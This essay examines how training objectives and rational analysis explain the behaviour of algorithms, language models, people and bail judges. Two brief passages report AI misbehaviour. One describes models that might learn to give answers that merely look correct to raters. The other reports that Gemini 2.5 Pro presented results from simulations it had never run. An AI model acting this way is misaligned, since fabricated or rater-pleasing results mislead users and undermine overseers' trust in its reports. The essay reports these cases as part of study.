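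The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, again without race, but gave each a different target. One predicted total cost, one predicted the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7 percent under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs instead of 16.5 percent. The inputs, fitting method and form of the output stayed the same, so the difference in who would get help came from the task alone.

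The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the reduction as 84 percent.

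Doctors corrected little of the original bias, although they could see the patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions, again among patients with similar scores, would have given 26.9 percent.

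Predicting cost was a reasonable task for the manufacturer to give the algorithm, because the programs are partly meant to save money. The researchers' alternative, need, is itself a proxy for benefit. Health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. To check this, they would have to estimate how each patient would do with and without the program, which is a much harder problem. A count of chronic conditions is probably a better proxy for benefit than cost is, but it is still a proxy.

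Cost also shows that a bad proxy can do well on some checks of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several of the checks that Jacobs and Wallach recommend. A measure should cover every relevant aspect of the construct, agree with other measures of it and predict related outcomes. Cost does fairly well on agreement and prediction, since sicker patients generally cost more. It fails on what Jacobs and Wallach call discriminant validity, because it also varies with access to care.

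Obermeyer and colleagues could find this failure because they had the algorithm's objective, which outsiders rarely see, and separate data on patients' health. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that needed only 1,024 patients to detect the same distortion. That method still compared outcomes already on record, so a hospital that kept only its bills would have nothing to compare them with.

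### Predictions from next-word prediction

The care algorithm has one main use, whereas a language model may translate a letter one moment and write a computer program the next. Its instructions change with each use, but its basic training stays the same. Developers show it enormous amounts of text, mostly from the Internet, and adjust it to predict each next word from the words before. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that we should start from this task. When a language model does arithmetic, they said, we should think of it as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems."

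McCoy and colleagues draw on biology in their argument. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends less on stored seeds. A body shaped for one purpose can also have problems when it takes on another. The human spine evolved from that of animals that walked on four legs, which may be one reason why humans, who walk on two, get back pain. The researchers looked for similar problems in language models.

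They began with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how likely the input would be if that output were the right one. The second is how common the output is in general. Consider a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one message can produce a given coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and it shouldn't matter how common the message is. But a trained network rarely assigns exactly zero to anything. Suppose its first factor is 0.6 for the correct message, which is unusual, and 0.1 for a wrong message that is 100 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.6 to 10, so the wrong message scores much higher.

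McCoy and colleagues claim that a system trained on this problem will tend to behave as if it calculated these two factors. Their analysis is computational-level because they do not claim that the network actually calculates them. They predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, and that the probability of the input would have a weaker effect.

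They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. For the cipher, they took 100 sentences from a news site, made a less likely set by swapping in unexpected words of the same length, and a still less likely set by shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the most likely messages and 13 percent of the least likely. In another test, it counted the letters in a list. Ku and colleagues report that it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 percent when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks. When the cipher moved letters 12 places instead of the more usual 13, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

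GPT-4 could spell 99.9 percent of 1,000 sampled words, so an inability to spell doesn't explain these errors. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for a model, not that any are impossible for it.

Some of these results are better evidence about training than others. A person reading a smudged note also guesses the more plausible word, so a preference for likely messages could appear in any reader who knows the language and is unsure of the text. The counting test is stronger evidence, because how often people write "30" has nothing to do with how many letters are in a list. The comparison of ciphers is also stronger evidence. Someone who knows how to move letters back 13 places can also move them back 12, but Internet text contains far more examples of the 13-place cipher.

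The training task can also be described in more than one way. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that people produce the training text with the help of symbolic systems such as grammar, logic and programming languages. A network that learns to predict the text is therefore learning to approximate those systems. Under this description, a model should produce grammatical sentences it has never seen. Even GPT-2, an early model, did so, and about 67 percent of its sentences had a structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Both descriptions are true of the same training, but describing the task as approximating symbolic systems leads researchers to look for rules that carry over to new cases, rather than for errors on unlikely text.

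### What further training changed

Language models now get other training besides next-word prediction. Developers also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, but McCoy and colleagues set that phase aside because it was much shorter than the training on next-word prediction. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful outputs. The model learned to work through reasoning problems in a series of written steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering.

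McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1. It did much better than the earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. At first, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 percent. The difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. Given words that all began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

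Although o1 was equally accurate on both kinds of acronym, it used far more tokens, or pieces of text, in its chain of thought for the rare kind. This measure of effort is useful because it can show a difference even when a model gets every answer right. The preview of o1 is now two years old, and later models may well decode all of these messages correctly. To find out whether probability still affected them, one would have to look at how much they write before answering, or give them harder messages. McCoy and colleagues did not repeat the counting test on o1, because its high cost per question led them to leave out the larger sets of examples. The figures for 29 and 30 are therefore best read as a historical result about GPT-4.

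Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's training in reasoning. With a shift of three letters, it decoded every message made of real English words but only 28 percent of those made of nonsense words. In another version of the test, they asked it to write out the table of letter substitutions before answering. The tables were correct, but only 10 percent of its answers were correct for real words with a shift of six letters, so GPT-4o could state the rule but not apply it reliably. Musawi and Lu think it had memorised the coded forms of common words. The preference for likely answers that McCoy and colleagues describe could also produce much of the gap between real and nonsense words, and the decoding results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

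McCoy and colleagues say that a complete analysis of a system such as o1 has to consider every kind of training it has had. This is sensible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because we can attribute o1's successes to its training in reasoning and its failures on unlikely text to next-word prediction. To predict how large each effect should be, we would need to know how much each kind of training shaped the model, and OpenAI has not published those details. We can still test the direction of the effect, because the theory predicts that unlikely answers should not be easier for o1 than likely ones. For now, describing o1's task as "solving reasoning problems" is the better way to predict how often it will be right, though "predicting the next word" is still useful for predicting where it will go wrong.

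### Is the training objective the model's own?

Ku and colleagues recommend starting from the training objective because it is one of the few things about a language model that we understand well. The developers wrote the objective down, but that doesn't mean the model pursues it or that we can use it to work out what the model does.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) criticise a common version of this inference, in which some researchers argue that a model trained only to predict words can't be doing anything more sophisticated than stitching words together by their statistics. They reply that simple objectives can give rise to complicated ones. Evolution favours survival and reproduction, for example, and it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. They also cite research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the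 state that contains Dallas. One step inside the network goes from Dallas to Texas, and another goes from Texas to Austin. The model acquired this procedure because it helped with prediction, although nothing in the training objective is specific to states or capitals.

The comparison with evolution also shows that an agent's aims can differ from what selection favoured. McCoy and colleagues mention the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which developed when calories were scarce. Scarcity explains the taste, but someone eating a doughnut isn't trying to survive a famine. Similarly, selection favoured reproduction, but people who use contraception aren't trying to reproduce.

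Treating next-word prediction as the goal of a model in use has a more basic problem. During training, the loss function compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next in a document. When somebody asks the trained model a new question, there is no such document to compare its answer with. As with the bail model's fixed trees, the objective helps explain how the model acquired its policy, but the model need not be optimizing it when it answers.

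This objection doesn't affect most of McCoy and colleagues' argument. They need only assume that training the model to predict the next word gave it certain tendencies, just as natural selection gave nutcrackers good memories. The cipher results would be just as informative if the model didn't want anything. The objection does count against the stronger claim that a language model is really just a next-word predictor.

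One training objective can be compatible with several aims. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. The model could come to aim for correct answers, or for answers that look correct to the raters. When the raters judge correctly, both aims lead to the same reward, so we can't tell from the objective or from the model's record on those questions which aim it has, if it has either. Questions that the raters get wrong are more informative, because the two aims lead to different answers. Even so, researchers have proved that behaviour can't identify an agent's goal without some assumption about how well the agent pursues it.

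## Does assuming that the agent does its task well explain what it does?

The simplest assumption about how well an agent pursues its goal is that it does so as well as possible. The psychologist John Anderson built a research method on this assumption in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). After years of working on theories of the mind's mechanisms, he doubted that the available evidence could show which one was right. His alternative, rational analysis, was to study people's environment, work out the best way to behave in it, and predict that people behave that way.

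### Six steps and some white bars

Anderson's first step is to state the agent's goal, and the second is to describe its environment mathematically. In an example from Zednik and Jäkel's *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, a participant sees a white bar on a black screen and has to say whether it belongs to category A or B. The goal is to make as few mistakes as possible. Half the bars are As and half are Bs. The As average 10 cm and the Bs 12 cm, and in both categories the lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm.

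The even split is the prior, the probability of each category before the bar appears. The likelihood is the probability of a given bar length if the bar is an A, or if it is a B. The third step is to assume as few limits on the agent's computing power as possible, and here we can start with none.

The fourth step is to derive the best behaviour. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior by the likelihood for each category and compare the results. For a bar of length x, this gives

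P(B | x) / P(A | x) = e^(2(x − 11))

At 11 cm the two categories are equally probable. At 11.5 cm B is 2.7 times as probable as A, so its probability is 73 percent. At 12 cm the probability of B is 88 percent. The best policy is therefore to answer A below 11 cm and B above. Even this policy is wrong about 16 percent of the time, because the categories overlap. Psychologists call an imaginary participant who follows the best policy an ideal observer.

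The fifth step is to compare this policy with what people do. In experiments of this kind, a few people switch abruptly from A to B, but most switch gradually and are least consistent near the cutoff. Many also lean towards one answer.

The sixth step is to revise the analysis and repeat it. To explain the gradual switch, we can suppose that people see lengths imprecisely. If a participant's impressions of length have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the participant will call an 11.1 cm bar a B only 58 percent of the time, whereas the ideal observer always calls it a B. This revision is easy to defend because we can measure separately how well people tell lengths apart.

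A lean towards A is harder to explain. Suppose someone switches at 11.42 cm. This is the best policy if they believe that 70 percent of the bars are As, or if they know that the split is even but mind mislabelling an A 2.33 times as much as mislabelling a B. Zednik and Jäkel suggest a third possibility, that the participant is left-handed and finds the left-hand button, for A, easier to press. In each case the person would be doing the task perfectly as they see it, and we can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

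### Four cards

The most famous rational analysis concerns a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Logically the answer is E and 7, because only those two could break the rule. Fewer than 10 percent of people choose them, and most choose E and 2.

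Reijula's *How could a rational analysis model explain?* describes how Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended the majority's choice of cards. On their account, people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world and try to learn whether vowels usually go with even numbers in that world or the two are unrelated. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. The best card to turn over is the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most, measured in bits, where one bit would settle the question.

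The answer depends on how common vowels and even numbers are. Oaksford and Chater argued that the categories people form rules about are usually rare, but they did not measure these two frequencies. Their model fits the experiments very well with a frequency of 0.22 for vowels and 0.27 for even numbers. About 19 percent of the letters in the alphabet are vowels, but half of all whole numbers are even. The table gives the expected gain for both sets of frequencies, assuming that under the first hypothesis 90 percent of vowels have an even number on the back.

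| Card | Gain in bits with frequencies 0.22 and 0.27 | Gain in bits with frequencies 0.19 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| K | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With the first set, the two best cards are the ones most people choose, but with the second they are the ones a logician would choose. So the claim that people do this task well depends on people applying everyday assumptions to a puzzle about letters and numbers. They may do this, and one could test it by telling people how common each kind of card is and seeing whether their choices change. Reijula complains that rational analyses seldom use data from a range of environments.

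### Probabilities that should add up

Some standards of good reasoning apply in any environment. Whatever the weather is like in England, the probability of rain tomorrow and the probability of no rain must sum to 1. Someone whose probabilities break such rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of an agent that puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.5 on the only alternative. It should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the first outcome occurs and $0.50 for a similar ticket on the second. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends $1.10 to get back $1.

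Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each event or combination separately and put the answers into sums that should come to zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The models' sums were wrong in the same way as people's. When a sum had as many plus terms as minus terms, the errors roughly cancelled. With one extra plus term, the total was too high, and with two, the error was about twice as large. The larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

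One explanation of the human pattern, the Bayesian Sampler, is that people bring a few instances of an event to mind and then adjust the frequency towards one half, as is sensible with little data. If someone draws N samples and β is the strength of the adjustment, the average judgment of an event with underlying probability θ is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Every term contributes an extra 0.1, so the sum above comes to 0.1 instead of zero. But the probabilities of an event and its negation still sum to 1, so the simplest check would miss this kind of incoherence.

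Newer models do much better. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the profiles of 553 Americans who had judged which candidate would win various states in the 2020 presidential election. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation nearly always summed to 1, while people's often did not. GPT-5 sometimes rated "A and B" as more probable than one of the two events but, unlike some people, never as more probable than both. The comparison is a little uneven, because the people answered before the election and GPT-5 learned from text written after it.

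The result also depends on how researchers ask for a probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with its reasoning turned off. When they used the probability it assigned to "yes" as its first word, the probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to a number that differed from 1 by 0.29 on average. When they asked it to write down a probability, the average difference was 0.12. Li and colleagues also point out that a perfect result would prove little. Given three possible labels, a system that always answered 1/3 for "it is this one" and 2/3 for "it is not" would pass every check, even though its answers would contain no information about the case.

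A model's consistency also depends on whether it has access to its earlier answers. For almost every model and rule that Filbry and colleagues tested, forecasts from separate conversations broke the rule more than half the time. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model that has just written 0.7 can get the next answer by subtraction, so this result shows that it can apply the rule, not that its estimates are stable. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of stock returns, and found that irrelevant details in the question could increase incoherence tenfold.

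In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models a harder test. Suppose a model judges from a news source's record that the source is 70 percent likely to be careful, and that a report is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful and 50 percent likely if not. When asked directly in a new conversation, the model should then put the chance that the report is true at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the implied figure by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

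Zhu and Griffiths had suggested that the human-like errors came from training on next-word prediction. Potash's results make it unlikely that all language models share a single bias, because Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its own components implied and Gemini's tended to be lower. Coherence is a good first approximation for the best current models on questions like these, though it was not for GPT-4. In all seven models, larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors, so a user who doesn't know the right answers can still use inconsistency to tell which of a model's answers to distrust.

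### Five dollars or a gamble

Someone who wants to maximise expected money should choose a 10 percent chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. Ku and colleagues report that earlier language models chose between gambles almost perfectly by this standard if they wrote out their reasoning first. When they did not, their choices were erratic and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the same difference in newer models. Those that reasoned first also complied better with the axioms of rational choice, one of which is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

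In a table from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose between gambles and sure options better than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini took 83 percent of the gambles that were better than the sure option and 54 percent of those that were worse. GPT-5.2 took 99 percent of the better gambles and 3 percent of the worse ones.

Studies from 2025 are less consistent. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued gambles at almost exactly their expected value. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models' choices changed with how the researchers framed the options, and the size of the effect varied across scenarios. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports mixed results. Three of its five models outscored people in a gambling task, but according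 to the fitted parameters, all five distorted probabilities more than people did.

Maximising expected money is also only one way to be rational. If the value of money to someone grows with its square root, $5 is worth about 2.24 units and a 10 percent chance of $100 is worth 1, so they should take the $5. GPT-5.2 took only 28 percent of the gambles whose expected payoff exactly equalled the sure amount. We could describe the model as mildly cautious, or as maximising expected money and usually choosing the sure option when the two are equal.

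When Tak and colleagues prompted a small Qwen model to feel fear, it stopped gambling altogether. In the example they print of its reasoning, the model concludes that the gamble is better but declines it because the user wants it to show fear. It therefore did its task well if the task was to act frightened, but not if it was to make money.

### The charge of emptiness

Critics of rational analysis object most to choosing the task to suit the behaviour. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, called Bayesian models of the mind "significantly unconstrained" because few draw on evidence about mental processes or base their assumptions about the environment on measurements. Oaksford and Chater's frequencies, for example, were not based on measurements. Similarly, a bail judge who jails nearly everyone charged with assault would count as optimal under an objective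 F that penalises violence very heavily.

The vision scientist Barton Anderson (not the Anderson of the six steps) went further and called the computational level a fiction that arose from a misleading comparison with programming. A programmer can specify what a program should compute before writing it, but nobody wrote a specification for the brain.

Chater and other Bayesians replied that Jones and Love were attacking a position nobody held. They said that they had never dismissed mechanisms, and that a claim about which problem the mind solves implies nothing about how it solves it. This answers the complaint that they ignored mechanisms but not the complaint about free choices. A better answer to the second complaint is to fix the prior independently of the behavior being explained. Zednik and Jäkel cite Zhiyong Yang and Dale Purves, who used a laser scanner to measure how far away objects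 are in everyday scenes. An ideal observer with those distances as its prior would see several well-known illusions of space. Because Yang and Purves got their prior from the scenes and not from the illusions, their explanation could have failed to predict what people see.

Zednik and Jäkel accept that researchers have no agreed standards for revising an ideal observer and may arrive at conflicting explanations, but they defend the method as the start of a search for mechanisms. Once we have stated the problem, we can ask how engineers and statisticians solve such problems and test whether the brain does something similar.

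Statisticians often estimate a probability by drawing samples when an exact calculation is too hard, so the Bayesian Sampler proposes that people may do the same. If they do, repeated judgments of the same event should vary most when its probability is near one half and least when it is near 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern in language models as well as in people. But the models' answers fit a rival theory about equally well. In that theory, people keep an accurate count of instances and sometimes misread it. The search for a mechanism has led to two that researchers can test, but it hasn't yet shown which is right.

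Even a perfect fit between a model and people's behavior wouldn't show that they behave that way because it is best. They might have had no alternative, or have come to behave that way by accident. Evolution doesn't guarantee the best solution either, since a creature only has to do better than its competitors. Reijula concludes that these models often explain what it is best to do in an environment, not what people actually do. A court could still use a model of flight risk to learn which policy would best serve a stated aim, even if no judge followed that policy.

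### Surprising words

A dispute about reading shows how a theory can become empty without anyone noticing. Surprisal theory says that a word is hard to process to the extent that it is unexpected. The surprisal of a word is −log q, where q is its probability in that context according to some language model, and the theory predicts that

difficulty = a × surprisal + b

where a is a positive constant and b is a baseline that may differ between contexts. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proved that some language model satisfies this equation for practically any pattern of difficulty.

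Suppose a sentence could continue with one of three words, whose difficulties are 1, 2 and 3. If we give each word a probability proportional to e^(−difficulty), the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprisals, using natural logarithms, are then 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, and we recover the original difficulties by adding 0.59 to each. The same method would work if the third word were the easiest. The proof requires only a mild condition, which holds if the difficulty of finishing a sentence never exceeds some fixed limit.

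In practice, researchers chose q by assuming that readers' expectations match the statistics of written text. This made the theory testable, because a model that predicts text better should then also predict reading times better. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that this holds only up to a point, after which larger models predict reading times less well. Other researchers have trained models on the reading times themselves. A flexible enough model can fit any pattern of reading times this way, although in one such study the trained models still failed to reproduce some effects of limited memory.

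Cotterell's proof shows that surprisal theory needs a q that comes from somewhere other than the reading times. It doesn't show that the theory is false, or that every version of it is empty. One proposal is to limit the model's memory of the sentence to match what other experiments have shown about human memory. Michael Hahn and colleagues used a model with a fixed memory limit to predict how people would read sentences with one clause nested inside another, and three experiments supported the predictions. But the underlying probabilities came from GPT-2, which the researchers had not chosen for its resemblance to a human reader.

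### When the best answer takes too long

Even when the goal, the prior and the likelihood are all fixed, the agent may be unable to find the best answer. Suppose a mechanic hears a strange noise from a machine with n possible faults, each either present or absent. To calculate the exact probability of one fault, the mechanic may have to consider every combination of the others, and there are about 2^n combinations in all. Thirty faults give about a billion combinations, and 60 give about 10^18, which would take a computer more than 36 years to check at a billion per second.

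The calculation is easier if the faults have separate symptoms, because the mechanic can then consider them one at a time. But no known method is fast for every such problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that because people solve problems in seconds with finite brains, a computational-level theory should attribute to them only functions that such a brain could compute in a realistic time.

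A theory can meet this requirement without describing the mechanism, but the requirement still rules out some theories. It also suggests how to repair them. If only k of the n faults interact, the work may grow like 2^k × n. With k = 10 and n = 60, that is about 61,000 steps instead of 10^18. The repaired theory makes a stronger claim than the original, because it predicts that people will struggle when many causes interact, even if there are few causes in total.

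Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that finding an answer guaranteed to be close to the best can be just as hard as finding the best one, so the common response that people only approximate the best answer often doesn't help. Suppose that only one combination of the 60 faults could have produced the noise. Every other combination has a probability of zero, so a near miss is no better than any other wrong answer, and a billion random guesses have about one chance in a billion of including the right one. Approximation works when the problem has some helpful structure, and a theorist who relies on approximation should say what that structure is.

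Filbry and colleagues describe a case in which it did work. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify imaginary proteins from measurements whose probabilities no formula could give exactly. The model correctly called for a simulation, but without a way to run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. With Python available, it wrote a working simulation and identified the proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian did. The problem was intractable only in that it had no exact formula. There were eight classes of protein, so random sampling could easily cover the possibilities, which it could not do for 60 interacting faults.

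### The price of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed to include the agent's limits in the definition of the best behaviour. In their *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the agent does not have to find the best answer. It has to use the best procedure h from the set H of procedures that its hardware can run:

h* = arg max [expected payoff of h − expected cost of computing h], for h in H

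Suppose a person can earn $1 by choosing the better of two options. The person imagines how things might turn out, and each imagined outcome points to the better option 70 percent of the time. If the person chooses the option that most of the imagined outcomes favor, the choice is right 70 percent of the time with one outcome, 78 percent with three and 84 percent with five. If the effort of imagining each outcome is as bad as losing 5 cents, the person does best to stop after one. The best number rises to three if the effort is equivalent to 3 cents, and to eleven if it is equivalent to 1 cent. A person who decides after little thought may therefore look lazy or hasty but be using a limited mind well.

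But the theorist can again choose freely, this time by setting the cost. For any odd number of outcomes the person imagines, some cost makes that number the best. Cotterell gives the same warning about reading, where a theorist can attribute any departure from the ideal to some limit if the limits are not fixed in advance. A theorist can abuse the set H in the same way, by leaving out every procedure that would have done better than the one people use.

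We can test the formula by using the cost inferred in one situation to predict what the same person does in another. If imagining three outcomes is best when the prize is $1, each must cost between about 2.6 and 4.2 cents. The person should then imagine at least five when the prize is doubled. If the person still stops at three, the theory is wrong about the cost, the procedure or both.

The effort of thinking may not be enough to explain why agents fall short of the best policy. Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared people and language models with the best policy on a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only slightly improved their choice of evidence. A theory that attributed every shortfall to the effort of thinking would have to explain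 this difference.

Researchers can measure the cost of reasoning directly, at least in language models. In Potash's test, DeepSeek V4-Pro used an average of 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol used 400. The full run cost $53 for DeepSeek and $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which was at least as coherent. By the formula, DeepSeek's extra reasoning looks like waste if the model's own objective includes the cost of those tokens. The user pays that cost, however, and it belongs in the model's objective only if training penalised long answers.

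## What counts as an input, and how can hidden information be told from error?

Whether a decision was good depends on what information the agent had. A judge who jails a defendant with a clean record may have misjudged the risk, or may have heard the defendant say something in court that no database contains. "Input" can mean the facts available to an agent (X), the facts as the agent perceives them (s(X)), or the past experience the agent brings to the case (D).

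### A judge, a risk model and a long case file

A language model given the whole case file as text has facts that the bail model's coded fields leave out, such as those in witness statements and letters from an employer. Unlike a judge in the courtroom, it has no information about the defendant's tone of voice unless somebody wrote it down.

Two agents can have the same facts available and still perceive different ones. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that people see sharply and in full colour only near the centre of their gaze, while a machine-vision system may receive an image that is equally sharp throughout. A person and a machine looking at the same photograph therefore start from different images. For the bail model there is almost no gap between X and s(X), because it uses the number entered in the field. A judge may skim the file,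 and a language model may process all of it without a sentence on page 200 affecting its answer.

We can check this with a language model because, unlike a judge's hearing, it can be rerun with one sentence changed, here from "missed two hearings" to "missed no hearings". If its estimate of the risk stays the same, the model either failed to register the sentence or gave it no weight. We can then ask it how many hearings the defendant missed. A correct answer suggests that the model registered the fact but gave it no weight, although the question may have directed it to a sentence it would otherwise have passed over.

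People and models differ most in their past experience. People learn mainly from their own cases and those of a few colleagues, as Rastogi and colleagues note, whereas a model may learn from narrow slices of many people's decisions. Like the bail model, judges never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. A language model's experience is the text it trained on, which may include news reports about the case in the file. GPT-5 had this kind of advantage when it estimated the chances in an election that was already over. Someone who controls the case file therefore doesn't control all the information a language model can use.

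Whether people or algorithms predict better can depend on the facts and experience available to them. An earlier experiment had found that ordinary people predicted reoffending as accurately as a statistical algorithm did. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people were not told after each answer whether they had been right. The algorithms also did better than people when both had a longer list of risk factors. The earlier finding therefore held for people who had a short list of risk factors and constant feedback, but bail judges work with neither.

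### Like constraints

Firestone mainly asks what we may conclude when a person and a machine behave differently. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has slipped. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they apparently expected things to fall.

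Allowing for physical limits can also confirm a difference in capacity. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

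Firestone asks for the same care with machines and suggests that researchers put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or adapt the task to suit each. For example, image classifiers often have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so a fair test might make people choose from that list too. The demands of a test can also hide what a machine can do, a problem that *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* raises for language models. Likewise, a judge who ranks defendants well may do badly in an experiment that asks for percentages.

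This need not conflict with Rastogi and colleagues' complaint about experiments in which people could know nothing that the model didn't, because the two designs answer different questions. Giving a judge only the bail model's fields tests whether the judge or the model makes better use of the same facts, while leaving the judge in the courtroom tests which makes better decisions in practice. A judge could make worse use of the shared facts than the model and still make better decisions in court.

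Most of the evidence about bail comes from old court records, so researchers can't limit what the judges knew. They have to work out from the rulings what the judges might have known.

### Two puzzling rulings

Suppose that, based on the records, Adams has a 10 percent risk of missing court and Baker has a 30 percent risk, but the judge jails Adams and releases Baker.

A simple rule weighs the expected harm of release against the cost of detention. Write p for the risk, H for the harm done if the defendant misses court, and C for the cost of keeping the defendant in jail. The judge should detain when

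p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is above C/H. If a missed hearing is five times as bad as a detention, the cutoff is 20 percent, and the judge should have released Adams and jailed Baker.

The judge may have had private information that would make both rulings follow from the rule. Perhaps Adams talked about leaving the state, and defendants who miss court talk that way three times as often as those who appear. Adams's odds of missing court then rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25 percent risk. Perhaps Baker's employer came to the hearing, and employers come half as often for defendants who miss court as for those who appear. Baker's odds then fall from 3:7 to 1.5:7, an 18 percent risk.

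Or the judge may have had a different aim. If Adams faces an assault charge and the judge considers Adams's disappearance twelve times as bad as detention, the cutoff is about 8 percent. If Baker is raising three children alone and the judge considers jail twice as bad as usual, the cutoff is 40 percent. With these cutoffs, both rulings again follow from the recorded risks.

Finally, the judge may have made a mistake. Adams turned up in dirty clothes and seemed like a 25 percent risk. The judge skimmed Baker's file, missed an earlier failure to appear and guessed 15 percent.

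| Explanation | Adams (jailed) | Baker (released) |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | True risk 25%, cutoff 20% | True risk 18%, cutoff 20% |
| Different aim | True risk 10%, cutoff 8% | True risk 30%, cutoff 40% |
| Mistake | Judge believes 25%, truth 10%, cutoff 20% | Judge believes 15%, truth 30%, cutoff 20% |

The rulings are the same in every row. The outcomes hardly help, because Adams is in jail and can't miss court, and Baker will probably appear even if the risk really is 30 percent. The same difficulty arises generally when we infer goals from behaviour. We can do better with thousands of rulings, but only by adding assumptions.

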